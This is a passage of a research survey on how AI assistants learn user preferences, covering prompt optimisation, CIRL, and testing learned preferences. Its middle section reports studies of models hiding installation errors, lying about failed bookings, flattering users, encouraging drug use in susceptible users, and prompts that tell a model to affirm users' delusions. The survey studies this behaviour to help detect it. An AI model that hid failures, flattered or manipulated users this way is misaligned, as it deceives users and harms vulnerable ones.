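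TextBO was tested on images for eight advertising campaigns, with five starting prompts and ten rounds, for a total of 50 evaluations after the initial ones. It raised the average rating out of 5 by 0.39. A simplified version of GEPA, which was the same procedure with one edit and one step per evaluation, raised it by 0.32. TextBO's gain was 23.5% larger for the same number of evaluations.

The saving may be smaller with a real user. Gemini 2.5 Flash simulated the consumers who gave the ratings and also served as the critic, so the critic was predicting ratings from its own underlying model. Each evaluation also averaged 200 ratings, which removes most of the noise that a single user's judgement would contain. If the critic misjudges a user's taste, a bad edit uses up one of her evaluations, but step 3 usually rejects it.

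### Comments as well as choices

A choice between two drafts gives at most one bit of information. If the user adds "I nearly missed the budget warning", the reflection model also gets information about what to change. *Feedback Descent* (Lee, Boen and Finn, 2025) builds a search around such comments. A language model rewrites the current best prompt using all the comments so far. An evaluator then compares the new version with the old one, picks a winner and explains the choice. The search keeps the explanation even if the new version loses.

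Lee and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, the speed of the search doesn't depend on how many aspects of the text could change, as long as the comments point in the right direction. Without such comments, the number of attempts can grow exponentially with the number of aspects. In practice the advantage is less clear, partly because GEPA also uses comments. Feedback Descent and GEPA each led in four of eight comparisons on GEPA's benchmarks, with differences ranging from 7.7 points in favour of Feedback Descent to 8.8 points in favour of GEPA. The comments came from automatic checks of which requirements an answer had met, so these results don't show how well Feedback Descent works with a person's comments.

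Comments could save a user many comparisons, but some apply to only one report, and others contradict each other as her needs change. Feedback Descent adds every comment to one history and has no rule for deciding which still apply.

### Replacing the user with a model

A language model can make far more comparisons than a person. *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (Wu, Verma and colleagues, 2025) uses a dueling bandit in which a language model, rather than the user, makes the comparisons. The main experiments used 30 rounds of 25 duels, or 750 comparisons, and a user making one comparison each morning would need about two years to do the same.

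To choose which two prompts to compare next, their method keeps a Beta distribution for the probability that one prompt beats another, for each pair of prompts. It draws a random value from each distribution and selects the prompt that wins the most of these simulated duels. It then draws again to select the strongest rival that earlier duels haven't clearly ruled out. Prompts with few duels have wide distributions, so the method still selects them sometimes. *Duel-Evolve* (2026) describes a variant that combines all the duels into one set of Bradley–Terry scores.

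Among methods that don't use an answer key, this one had the highest accuracy on 13 of 16 reasoning tasks, but its results depend heavily on the judge. When two prompts led to different answers about geometric shapes, the judge, Llama 3.3, picked the right one only 59% of the time. In a test with 20 candidate prompts, the search found the best one by the fourth round with a perfect judge, but with Llama on this task it stayed at around the sixth to eighth best. Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked the right answer 87% of the time and led to better prompts. More duels with the same judge can average out random errors, but not a consistent bias.

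For open-ended questions, Wu and colleagues prompted the judge to consider accuracy, completeness, relevance and clarity. By those standards, a full-page summary could easily beat the five lines our user wants. To replace her, a judge needs information about her own preferences, and there are two obvious ways to provide it.

A developer can train the judge on the user's past choices, as Lin and colleagues do with their small network. The judge's estimates are then based on real evidence, but they are least reliable for drafts unlike any she has compared, and a long search will produce many of those. The developer can instead simulate the user from a description of her. A simulated user can write comments and answer questions as well as choose, but where the description has gaps, it has to guess what such a person would want. With either substitute, it makes sense to save some of the user's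 own comparisons for the final few prompts.

Written criteria carry a similar risk. *PrefPO* (Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari, 2026) uses a judge that compares outputs against criteria in ordinary language, and a second model that rewrites the losing prompt. The judge never sees the prompts, so a prompt can't win just because it includes a promise of good results. Even so, the second model met the criteria in some cases by making the prompt stricter than the original request, for example by lowering a 300-word limit to 200.

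### How prompt search differs from CIRL

Prompt search usually ends with one text, whereas a CIRL assistant keeps a belief about what the user wants. During the search, Lin and colleagues have estimates for all 200 prompts and a measure of what remains untested, but the deployed assistant receives only the winning prompt. Like any written preference, that prompt can include exceptions nobody planned for, but it leaves out the uncertainty that might justify asking the user a question. CODuel keeps a belief about the user, as a CIRL assistant does, but can choose only among six texts.

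CIRL also needs an explicit user model. GEPA has none and uses every score as if it accurately reflected what the user wants, so if a user approves long drafts because editing is tiresome, the search will favour prompts that produce long drafts. The methods based on duels do have a user model, the Bradley–Terry formula, but it covers only choices between two responses that the user can see. Limiting the user to such choices helps with the user who accepted 60 of 100 long drafts. If she sees a long and a short draft side by side, she can have the short one without editing anything, so her choice is better evidence of the length she wants. She may still tend to pick whichever draft comes first. Showing the drafts in random order stops this habit from favouring one prompt, although the habit still adds noise.

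The largest difference is the user's role. In CIRL she can choose her actions to teach the assistant, and the assistant interprets them with that in mind. In a duel, the algorithm chooses what she compares and assumes that she picks the response she likes better. Suppose she wants five lines without bullet points, but must choose between five lines with them and eight lines without. She might prefer to read the five-line draft today but pick the other to get rid of bullet points in future. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, her choice would be treated as evidence that she likes the eight-line draft more. Comments let her teach openly, but Feedback Descent doesn't require the model to consider why she made one comment and not another.

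### What an assistance game would require

A prompt can determine how an assistant behaves throughout a conversation, including when it asks questions and what it remembers. Prompt search could therefore look for a good policy in an assistance game, but it would have to maximise a different quantity:

maximise over π: E[ Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, uₜ, aₜ; θ) ]

Each trial draws a θ from the prior and gives it to a simulated user and the scorer. The assistant, with prompt π, sees only the conversation so far. The reward covers the whole interaction, including the time the user spends answering questions.

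In the contract example, "Do you want five lines or a full page?" would score zero if the scorer judged it as a summary. When the whole conversation is scored, a prompt that makes the assistant ask first averages 0.9, and one that always produces five lines averages 0.6. The search could then select the prompt that asks first without anyone rewarding questions directly.

This would find an assistant policy that works well with one fixed user model, as AssistanceZero does with a neural network. To solve the full game, the search would also have to improve the user's policy, perhaps by alternating between a prompt for the assistant and one for the simulated user. The assistant and simulated user could then settle on a code that no human user knows, like the one in which staples mean paperclips, so people would have to test the result.

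None of these prompt-search methods solves an assistance game. Most of them score single responses, and Wu and colleagues leave longer conversations to future work. Puech and colleagues come closest, because CODuel keeps a belief and considers what it will learn from a choice. But its tutor can't ask a question or write a new prompt, and its students don't adapt their choices to what the tutor believes. REVOIR divides assistance into prompted steps, so one could start by searching over those prompts and scoring complete conversations.

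## Detecting feedback that rewards the wrong behaviour

A search for better prompts keeps the prompts that raise the score. If the score comes from a user's approval, it can rise while the assistant serves the user less well. This can happen in three ways.

- She can't see the relevant facts. A report warns of a budget cut and the summary leaves the warning out. She hasn't read the report, so she gives the summary a thumbs-up.
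- She likes being agreed with. She mentions that she expects a project to finish on time, and then gives a higher rating to a summary that plays down a delay than to one that opens with it.
- The assistant changes her. After a month of summaries that lead with whichever department is in trouble, she acquires a taste for office drama and rates them above the plain summaries she used to prefer.

If she read the full report, she would withdraw her approval of the summary that omits the warning. She might still prefer the one that plays down the delay. Her taste for office drama would be sincere no matter how much she knew.

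### Users who see part of what happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, studied RLHF with an evaluator who sees only part of what the assistant did. She forms a belief about the rest and judges by the reward she expects. Training therefore maximises the apparent reward

G_obs(o) = Σ B(s | o) G(s)

where o is what she saw, B(s | o) is the probability she gives to the full course of events s, and G(s) is the true total reward.

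In one of the paper's examples, an assistant installs software and can hide error messages from the log that the user reads. Suppose that installation works half the time, and that the user values a success at 3, a visible failure at −1, and a hidden failure at −2 because she discovers it later. Installing is then worth 1 on average if errors are shown and 0.5 if they are hidden. But a silent log could also mean that the assistant never tried, which is worth 0. If she thinks there is a 20% chance that silence means a hidden failure, she values a silent log at 0.2 × −2 = −0.4. Hiding errors then appears to be worth 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 1.3, which is more than showing them. With these figures, training on her feedback favours hiding errors whenever she puts that chance below 50%.

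Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*, because the policy gains approval by making the user overestimate the result. In the opposite fault, *overjustification*, the assistant gives up real value to stop the user underestimating its work. For example, a user who suspects that a silent log means the assistant skipped the job will reward a long, detailed log, even if she would rather not read one. They prove that if what the user sees is fully determined by what happened, and her approval ranks a suboptimal policy above a truly optimal one, then the suboptimal policy must show at least one of the two faults relative to the optimal one.

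One remedy is for the user model to include what the user can see. Lang and colleagues tried this with a simulated evaluator in four versions of the installation task. The usual method chose a wrong policy in all four. The corrected method chose the best policy in three, though the researchers attribute one of these successes to luck. In the fourth, a successful installation looked the same whether or not the assistant had been ready to hide errors, so no number of comparisons could have determined separate values for the two cases. The method also requires a model of what the user believes when she sees a silent log, but the researchers prove that a small mistake about her beliefs causes only a small mistake in the learned reward, provided her choices determine the reward.

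Users also choose which answers to check. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (2026) analyses a company that wants its model to look reliable to users who check an answer more often when it surprises them. If the company advertises high enough precision, the model's best strategy is to shift its answers towards what users already think, even though nobody rewards agreement.

### Users who like agreement

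*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to affirm what the user believes or feels when it should correct or question it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training on human comparisons makes it worse. Suppose a learned reward gives g points more to every response that agrees with a false claim than to every response that corrects it. Training then multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(κg), where κ is the strength of the optimisation. A model that initially agreed 20% of the time agrees 40% of the time when κg = 1 and 65% when κg = 2. A model that almost never agreed initially barely changes. Sampling many responses and keeping the one with the highest reward has a similar effect, so a developer can't avoid the problem just by freezing the weights.

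Shapira and colleagues trace the gap g to bias in the comparisons and derive the smallest penalty on agreement that stops training from increasing sycophancy. In their experiments, such gaps were common and changed the model's behaviour in every configuration.

The bias in real comparisons seems weaker than this account might suggest. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) graded tens of thousands of responses from three collections of human judgements. They counted how often the preferred response was more agreeable than its rival and subtracted how often it was less agreeable. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. Much of this difference came from cases where agreement was appropriate, such as responses to correct factual claims. For mistaken claims about morality or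 relationships, however, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena collects votes from ordinary users of an open platform, whereas Community Alignment recruited annotators in five countries for a study of diverse values. The size of the bias may therefore depend on who the judges are and what they are asked to do.

Personalisation had a clearer effect. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a matching user profile directly before a question, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 6.97 percentage points across 14 models. Earlier conversations that revealed a persona also increased such agreement, even when the persona was somebody else's. A written preference goes into the prompt in much the same way, but a note about summary length gives a model far less to agree with than a profile of the user's opinions.

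Researchers disagree about how much sycophancy comes from training on preferences. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) attributes part of the disagreement to a common measure, the rate at which models change their answers when users object. A model may change its answer because the objection had a large effect or because the model only weakly favoured that answer, and later training mainly affects how strongly the model favours its answer.

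### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked beneficial but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Because several things changed at once, the account doesn't establish how much the ratings contributed.

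The update did well in automated tests of behaviour, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the users' response. Two days after the rollout, the company changed the system prompt to reduce the harm, and the next day it began restoring the previous version of the model. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

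The trial with users was unlikely to expose the fault, because it measured whether people liked the responses, which is also what the new signal rewarded. The testers' unease was better evidence because it didn't depend on users' ratings. OpenAI has since said that it will treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the ratings look good.

### Different treatment for susceptible users

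An average rating can also hide harm to a small group. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that had already been through safety training, and trained it further on ratings from simulated users in four kinds of conversation.

In the booking conversations, the tool always failed and the user couldn't see the error. Users gave poor ratings when the model admitted the failure, so training led it to report success, carry on as if nothing had happened, or suggest that the trip was a bad idea. In political conversations, it learned to agree strongly with the user's opinions, however extreme. In conversations about whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, it left out the drawbacks, because the simulated users who went ahead enjoyed themselves and gave better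 ratings afterwards. These results correspond to hidden facts, agreement and influence, respectively.

The fourth kind resembled therapy. Some users wanted encouragement for harmful behaviour, such as drug use, and rewarded the model for giving it. The others rewarded sound advice. Each user's background contained clues about which group they belonged to. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to recognise and encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. A reviewer who read 50 randomly chosen conversations from such a system would have a 36% chance of seeing none from that 2%.

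Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity often showed little or no change after training, and when 2% of users were susceptible, they showed no difference. Adding ordinary safety data to the training improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful advice. Williams and colleagues also had another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking task the model stopped lying about whether bookings had succeeded and instead steered users away from booking, which is harder to detect.

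The experiments involved no real users, and the researchers designed the simulated ratings to be exploitable. The results therefore show what training can produce from such ratings, but not how many people give them. Even a small number of such people could matter, because in the 2% result a small minority was enough.

### Reading the strategy in an optimised prompt

Reinforcement learning stores what a model learns in its weights, which people can't read directly, while prompt optimisation stores it in text. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Caleb Biddulph and Micah Carroll (November 2026) tested whether storing what is learned as text makes it easier to catch *reward hacking*, which they define as behaviour that raises the proxy score and lowers the true reward. They built three tasks with deliberately flawed proxy scores.

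| Task | What raises the proxy score | What the true reward measures |
|---|---|---|
| Hinted MMLU: multiple-choice questions, half of which contain a hint at a wrong answer | The hinted answer if there is a hint, and the correct answer otherwise | The correct answer |
| Targeted Sycophancy: users ask about delusional ideas | Agreement if the user trusts AI, and a sensible reply if the user is sceptical | A sensible reply to everyone |
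| Word Chain: link two words through common phrases, then list reasons why each link might be invalid | A short chain that convinces a grader, who also reads the list of faults | A good chain, judged without the commentary, and honest self-criticism |

Targeted Sycophancy most closely resembles a personal assistant, because the model receives summaries of the user's past conversations. In one example, a 19-year-old has asked for a financial plan and promised to follow it exactly, without consulting any other source. The user now believes that a black car is following them and that a device in their body transmits their thoughts. The proxy score rewards the model for confirming these beliefs. For a sceptical user, it rewards showing empathy, offering a more realistic explanation, pointing out the lack of evidence, teaching relevant facts and suggesting that the user talk to somebody.

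Biddulph and Carroll used GEPA, the search that revises prompts by reflecting on scored examples, to write system prompts for Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 alternated as the reflection model. For comparison, the researchers trained the same Qwen model by reinforcement learning and examined the reasoning it wrote before each answer.

The highest-scoring prompt for Targeted Sycophancy divided users into "The Believer" and "The Skeptic". For believers, it instructed the model to open with a word such as "Absolutely", never to express doubt, and to cite fields such as quantum physics in support. With this prompt, the model agreed with the delusions of 92% of trusting users. The proxy score was 0.83 but the true reward was 0.46, and anyone who read the prompt could see the reason for the gap.

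To measure this more widely, the researchers took cases in which a model had exploited the flaw and asked a language model whether the prompt, or the written reasoning, described the exploit. Two people checked a sample of the judges' decisions and agreed with 88% of them. In Word Chain, among models that exploited the flaw at similarly high rates, the results were:

| Method | Exploits described in words |
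|---|---|
| GEPA, with instructions to look for exploits | 93% |
| GEPA without those instructions | 32% |
| Reinforcement learning | 1% |

In Targeted Sycophancy, the models that most often exploited the flaw described it in their reasoning 45% of the time. The figure would be about 75% with a different judge, Claude Opus 5, because it is often unclear whether a remark in the reasoning amounts to a strategy. The optimised prompts remained ahead with either judge. False alarms were rare in this task, with the judge flagging two of the 47 prompts that seldom led to the exploit.

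### Deleting the lines

A readable strategy can also be removed. Biddulph and Carroll had Gemini 3 Pro delete the parts of each prompt that encouraged the exploit and keep the rest. In one Targeted Sycophancy prompt, it deleted the test for whether a user was trusting and all the instructions for users who were. The remaining instructions, originally for sceptical users, now applied to everyone: start with empathy, state that there is no scientific evidence, offer psychological or neurological explanations, recommend professional support and keep to the evidence.

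In all three tasks, the proxy score fell and the true reward rose. In Word Chain, the average true reward rose from 0.392 to 0.492, and the share of responses with the exploit fell from 47% to 25%. These figures come from only nine searches, and Gemini had a description of the exploit to remove. With only a general definition of reward hacking, Gemini raised the true reward in Word Chain to just 0.412 and left the exploit in 43% of responses, because it did not count instructions such as "Do NOT include critique" as an exploit. In the other two tasks, the general definition worked about as well as the specific description.

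This is encouraging for assistants that learn through prompts, but several features of the experiment made the exploits easier to find. Three of the four versions of the search told the reflection model to look for them. Without that instruction, only one search in Targeted Sycophancy and one in Word Chain produced prompts that led to the exploit more than 60% of the time, so the experiment gives little evidence about what an ordinary search would write. The exploits were also simple enough to describe in a sentence and carry out without reasoning. For complicated exploits, such as those in programming tasks, the researchers expect written reasoning to reveal as much as a prompt. They tested only one model with the optimised prompts, and in two of the three tasks no prompt scored as high as reinforcement learning.

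A prompt also doesn't need to tell the model to do something it already does. In an earlier version of Word Chain, the model rarely criticised its own answers under any prompt, so the optimised prompts didn't have to mention the exploit. If an assistant's underlying model is already sycophantic, a search that rewards sycophancy may produce a prompt that shows no sign of it.

Some instructions cause the exploit indirectly. One Targeted Sycophancy prompt told the model to use jargon such as "Quantum" and "RFID", and the model responded by supporting delusions with pseudoscience. Biddulph and Carroll think a careful reader would notice lines like this. Ordinary preferences are harder to judge. "Leave out budget warnings" would immediately look wrong to the summary user, but "keep the tone positive" looks like a harmless style preference, even though it could have the same effect on a report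 full of bad news.

### What CIRL promises

In CIRL, the user's approval is evidence about the reward, not the reward itself. The reward R(s, u, a; θ) depends on what happens and on what the user wants. If she wants a ticket and the booking has failed, telling her that it succeeded earns no reward, and she loses the chance to book elsewhere. An assistant that maximises her thumbs-up has a reason to lie to her about the booking, but a CIRL assistant with an accurate model has a reason to report the error.

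Suppose an assistant is using a user's approval to learn whether she cares about budget warnings, but it has left one out of a summary. She can't see the omission, so she approves 80% of such summaries whether she cares or not. If the assistant's user model accounts for this, it multiplies the odds that she cares by 0.8/0.8 = 1 and learns nothing from her approval. It can discount her approval of flattery in the same way if the model also accounts for her tendency to approve of agreement.

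The protection disappears if the user model is wrong. Suppose the assistant wrongly assumes that she notices every omission, and so expects that she would approve only 20% of these summaries if she cared about the warnings. Each approval then multiplies the odds that she doesn't care by 4. After five approvals the odds have grown by a factor of 1,024, and the assistant leaves out the warnings in the mistaken belief that she doesn't care about them.

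The game is also harder to solve when some facts are hidden. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) studies games in which the user and the assistant each see only part of the world. These are as hard to solve as general cooperative games with private observations, so the shortcut that turns CIRL into a problem for a single decision-maker no longer applies.

### Preferences the assistant can change

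CIRL draws θ once and keeps it fixed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, by Carroll and colleagues, removes this assumption. In its model, the next state and the next θ both depend on the assistant's action:

T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

In the paper's main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. The first time it shows him one, Bob objects, and the reward is −100. But the content turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he values each later exposure at 100. If the system scores each step by Bob's preferences at that step, the total over H steps is −100 + 100(H − 1). This is positive for any H above 2, so the system maximises its total reward by converting him.

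An assistant that assumes a fixed θ would mistake Bob's enthusiasm after the change for evidence that he wanted conspiracy theories all along. Adding θ to the state would let the assistant predict the change correctly, but it would still need a rule for whether to rely on Bob's judgement from before the change or after it. Carroll and colleagues compare eight such rules and find a weakness in each.

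| What the assistant maximises | Weakness |
|---|---|
| Reward by the user's preferences at each moment | Changing the user can pay off, as with Bob |
| Reward by the user's final preferences | Any change is acceptable if the user ends up approving |
| Reward by the user's initial preferences | It can entrench views the user would have outgrown |
| Reward by the preferences the user would have had without the assistant | The assistant can't help the user improve on them, and may still influence the user |
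| Reward at each moment, with no influence allowed | The assistant may have to do almost nothing |
| Reward for the next step only | Influence that works at once, such as clickbait, still pays |
| Reward by one set of preferences chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| An efficient policy that is no worse than inaction by any preferences the user might come to have | Often only inaction qualifies |

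CIRL with a fixed θ is closest to using initial preferences. This protects Bob if he starts out disliking conspiracy theories. If he already believes them, it favours keeping him that way, even if he would later have changed his mind. Using initial preferences also doesn't always prevent influence. In another of the paper's examples, an assistant serves Derek's greatest ambition, which is to be a poet, and so pushes him into a life he then dislikes.

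Carroll and colleagues don't conclude that assistants should avoid all influence, since changing the user is the purpose of a tutor or a therapy chatbot. They point out that people help one another acceptably without a theory of which preferences count. A record of what the summary user asked for in the first week would at least show that her taste has shifted towards office drama. She could then decide whether she wants the old summaries back, though she would be judging by her new taste.

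## Testing whether the learned preferences are the user's

An assistant can earn a user's approval while being wrong about what she wants, so a good test needs evidence beyond the feedback the assistant learned from. The following procedure works for both a belief over θ and a written description.

1. Predict choices the assistant hasn't seen. Set aside some of the user's later choices and predict them from the learned preference. If the predictions are no better than a guess based on what most people choose, the assistant has learned nothing particular to her, or her choices are too inconsistent to predict.
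2. Try requests on which rival explanations disagree, and some to which the preference shouldn't apply. A failure here means that the assistant has misread the reason for her behaviour, or applies a real preference too widely.
3. Show her the preference in words. If she rejects a description that predicts her choices well, it may describe a habit she doesn't endorse, such as accepting long drafts because editing is tiresome.
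4. Measure how much work she saves. If she makes as many corrections as before, the assistant may know the preference but fail to follow it, or the preference may be too minor to matter.
5. Repeat the test after a few days and again after some months. If her choices already differ after a few days, she probably has no firm preference. If they differ only after months, her preference has probably changed.

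### Two explanations for ten edits

Suppose a user has edited ten drafts, each time turning a page of prose into five brief bullet points. "Prefers short text" and "prefers bullet points" fit all ten edits equally well, and both would correctly predict ten more edits of the same kind.

To tell whether the user prefers short drafts or bulleted ones, the assistant needs to offer her a choice in which the shorter draft has no bullet points. When she next asks for a meeting summary, it can offer a 40-word paragraph and a 150-word bulleted list that cover the same points.

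| Choice | "Prefers short" predicts | "Prefers bullet points" predicts |
|---|---|---|
| A page of prose or five brief bullet points | Bullet points | Bullet points |
| A 40-word paragraph or a 150-word list | Paragraph | List |
| A 40-word paragraph or a 40-word list | Either | List |

If she follows her preference 80% of the time, choosing the paragraph over the long list multiplies the odds for "short" by 0.8/0.2 = 4. Three such choices multiply them by 64. She may also like both features but care more about length. The last row tests this by comparing a list and a paragraph of equal length. If she regularly picks the list, she wants bullet points too.

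A correct description of a user's preference can still be too vague to use. In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, Gröner and Chiou (2026) found that a model correctly inferred that a user had shortened a summary significantly. But the description included no lengths, and later summaries didn't get shorter.

### How predictable a user can be

People don't always make the same choice twice, which limits how well any description of their preferences can predict their choices. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same pairs of responses twice, three days apart. They preferred the same response again 73.9% of the time if they had first rated it much better, and 58.6% of the time if they had first rated it slightly better.

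Suppose a person picks her usual favourite with probability p, independently each time. She then agrees with herself with probability p² + (1 − p)², so p is about 0.85 for the strong preferences and 0.71 for the slight ones. Even a perfect description of her preferences would predict no more than those shares of her choices. These limits are rough because there were only ten people, but they suggest that 70% accuracy on slight preferences may be about as good as possible.

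Twelve held-out choices are enough for a first check. If the pass mark is at least ten correct, a description that is right 85% of the time passes in 74% of tests, and one that is no better than a coin flip passes in 2%.

People sometimes rate responses inconsistently because they have no preference to learn. Ghafouri and colleagues examined cases in which people had given different ratings to identical responses. They attributed 57% of these cases to content that gave no basis for a stable preference, such as a greeting in reply to "Hello".

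A test also needs a comparison with other people's preferences. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, invited back 530 people from 52 countries who had rated AI responses two years earlier. Each person talked to four models without knowing which was which. The researchers had fine-tuned one model on the ratings, with a separate component for each person, and another on everyone's ratings pooled together. A third had a profile of the person in its prompt, and the fourth was a generic model. People preferred both fine-tuned models to the other two, but the personalised one was only marginally better than the pooled one. Without the pooled model, the researchers might have credited personalisation with a gain that came mostly from tastes people share. Because the ratings were two years old, the study may also have understated the benefit of personalisation.

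The benchmark in *Towards Natural Personalization* (March 2026) has 100 invented users with 13 preferences each. Ten of these appear in the user's past conversations, and the model has to infer the other three. For example, someone who buys cruelty-free cosmetics may also want eco-friendly cleaning products. The researchers padded the conversations with unrelated ones, up to 247,000 tokens in total, and then gave the model a request for which one of the preferences mattered.

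Scores fell as the history grew longer, and fell further when more of the padding came after the preference. Models also did worse on preferences they had to infer. On four-option multiple-choice questions, they scored far above the 25% expected from guessing. When the researchers showed one option at a time and asked whether it was suitable, scores were usually closer to chance, which was 50%. If a user dislikes something, the three wrong options all contain it, so the researchers suspect that models pick the odd one out. An open request is therefore a better test than a multiple-choice question.

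### A real preference in the wrong place

*Over-personalisation* is the use of a known preference where it doesn't belong. In an example from *PersEvalBench* (2026), a user who refuses to see tribute acts wants a restaurant for her parents' anniversary. The assistant recommends the "original" restaurant and compares this choice to her refusal to see tribute acts. In another, a user needs an urgent appointment with a dermatologist and can only manage private one-to-one sessions. The assistant treats her mild preference for female practitioners as the main criterion.

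*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) measures how common such errors are, using 1,700 questions based on the long conversation histories of 20 people. The questions test for irrelevant personal references, excessive agreement and repetitive answers. Adding a memory system lowered a model's score by 26.2% to 61.1%. With GPT-4o-mini, the score fell from 83.1 without memory to 56.0 with simple retrieval of past messages and 41.9 with MEMOS, a more elaborate system. On a separate test of recall, MEMOS scored 77.9 and simple retrieval 48.7, so a benchmark of recall alone would have favoured MEMOS, even though it over-personalised more.

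A model without memory has no personal details to misuse, so it is a hard baseline to beat. But the researchers also found that the memory systems retrieved entries even when none were relevant, and that the models gave those entries more than twice as much attention as the question. Filtering the entries helped only partly and often made useful personalisation worse.

A developer can test for this by keeping the preference fixed and changing the situation. *PairPref* (2026) uses pairs of situations to test when a stored preference should guide the answer. Two people who checked 200 of the pairs agreed almost every time, so the right answer seems clear to humans. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) distinguishes three cases, in which a preference can dominate the answer, support it, or be irrelevant to it. "Keep summaries to five lines" should dominate a summary of the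 morning report but have no effect when the same user asks for a full draft of a contract.

An assistant can also be too cautious. *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) counts it as a fault when an assistant asks the user a question she has already answered.

### Showing the user what the assistant has learned

*Promptile* describes a system that suggests fragments of a person's earlier prompts and lets that person see and revise what it has inferred about them. The system displays each fragment, such as "no more than fifty words", beside the new prompt, and the person can check where the fragment came from before using, rewording or deleting it.

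Sixteen students each read one academic paper with Promptile and another with ChatGPT, which had its memory switched on. They typed an average of 51 characters per task with Promptile, compared with 92 with ChatGPT. With Promptile they also tended to need fewer rounds of conversation (1.9 compared with 2.7), but spent slightly longer writing their prompts. They rated their agreement that they could change, remove or override a reused preference at 6.1 out of 7.

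Fifteen of the 16 participants changed at least one suggestion, though not always because it was wrong. One student explained that some suggestions didn't suit the current task. A user may delete a suggestion because they don't have that preference or because it doesn't apply to the task, so the assistant should find out which before it updates the preference. Each task lasted only 15 minutes, so the study doesn't show whether people's revisions make the inferred preferences more accurate over time.

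The list also has to be short enough to check. In Hao and colleagues' VARS system, the model that extracts preferences from conversations finds 97.5% of them, but only 37.7% of what it extracts is correct. A later ranking step is meant to filter out irrelevant entries, but a user who opened the full list would find mostly wrong entries.

A user's agreement with a description of her preferences is weaker evidence than it seems. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), 50 people chose between pairs of AI responses, and the researchers secretly swapped the chosen response for the other one in 200 trials. Even people who described the swapping in a questionnaire afterwards had missed most of the swaps. Someone who overlooks a reversed choice may also approve a wrong description of her preferences. A stricter check is to show the user the learned description next to a plausible false one and ask which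 is hers.

The developer should test that the assistant stops using a preference after the user deletes it. The over-personalisation tests in *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) include preferences that the user has explicitly removed.

### Measuring the work saved

Edit distance is an obvious way to measure a user's effort, but it measures satisfaction poorly. In a study by Gröner and Chiou, 30 people rated how well summaries suited an assigned audience and then edited them. The correlation between rating and edit distance was only −0.32. A tired user may leave a bad draft almost untouched, so developers should also collect occasional ratings.

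*MultiSessionCollab* (Mehri, Kargupta and colleagues, 2026) counts how often a user has to restate a preference. Its 100 simulated users each have three preferences and work through 20 problems in each of five subjects, one problem per session. The assistant can write notes about the user after each session and read them in later ones.

| Assistant model | Problems solved without memory | Problems solved with memory | Reminders per session without memory | Reminders per session with memory |
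|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 36.2% | 35.2% | 2.67 | 2.62 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34.0% | 35.5% | 2.63 | 2.11 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 42.4% | 45.5% | 3.00 | 2.65 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 41.8% | 46.4% | 2.98 | 1.96 |

Memory barely helped the Qwen model until the researchers trained it to write more complete notes. It then solved 39.6% of the problems and needed 2.01 reminders per session. Memory had therefore helped so little at first because the notes were incomplete.

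The simulated user makes progress only if a reply both helps and follows her preferences, whereas a real person can use a correct answer in the wrong format. The benchmark therefore ties solving problems to following preferences more closely than real life does. She also states her preference whenever the assistant violates it, so the benchmark tests the assistant's memory more than its ability to infer preferences.

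Mehri and colleagues also ran a study with 19 people. By the third session, coding conversations took a median of six turns with memory and ten without. The participants followed preferences the researchers had assigned them, so the study shows that memory can preserve a stated preference, but not that it can discover a person's own. Participants also found the memory less useful when the tasks alternated between writing, mathematics and coding.

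### Preferences that change

An assistant that has learned a user's preferences may be out of date next year because those preferences can change. PersonaMem-Evo, one of three benchmarks in *EvoArena* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026), tests whether a model can track such changes. For example, a user might enjoy strenuous hikes, avoid them after an injury, and then take up gentle walks. The benchmark has 505 multiple-choice questions about ten invented users, whose conversations average about 175,000 tokens. The researchers removed questions that a model could answer from the user's profile alone or without the conversations.

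With a standard memory system, eight models answered an average of 47.3% of the questions correctly, where guessing would give 25%. On average, they answered every question correctly for 40.0% of the evolving preferences. When the researchers added a log of each change to the memory, with the old version, the new one and the reason, the averages rose to 49.0% and 43.2%, though one of the eight models did worse.

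In a more detailed analysis, the log raised accuracy on questions about how a preference had developed from 46.6% to 51.7%. It didn't help with choosing between conflicting preferences, where accuracy was 29.5% without the log and 28.6% with it. Even without the log, the memory held all the necessary evidence for 92% of the questions about how a preference had developed. Most of the errors on those questions therefore came from misusing evidence the memory already held, which more storage alone won't fix.

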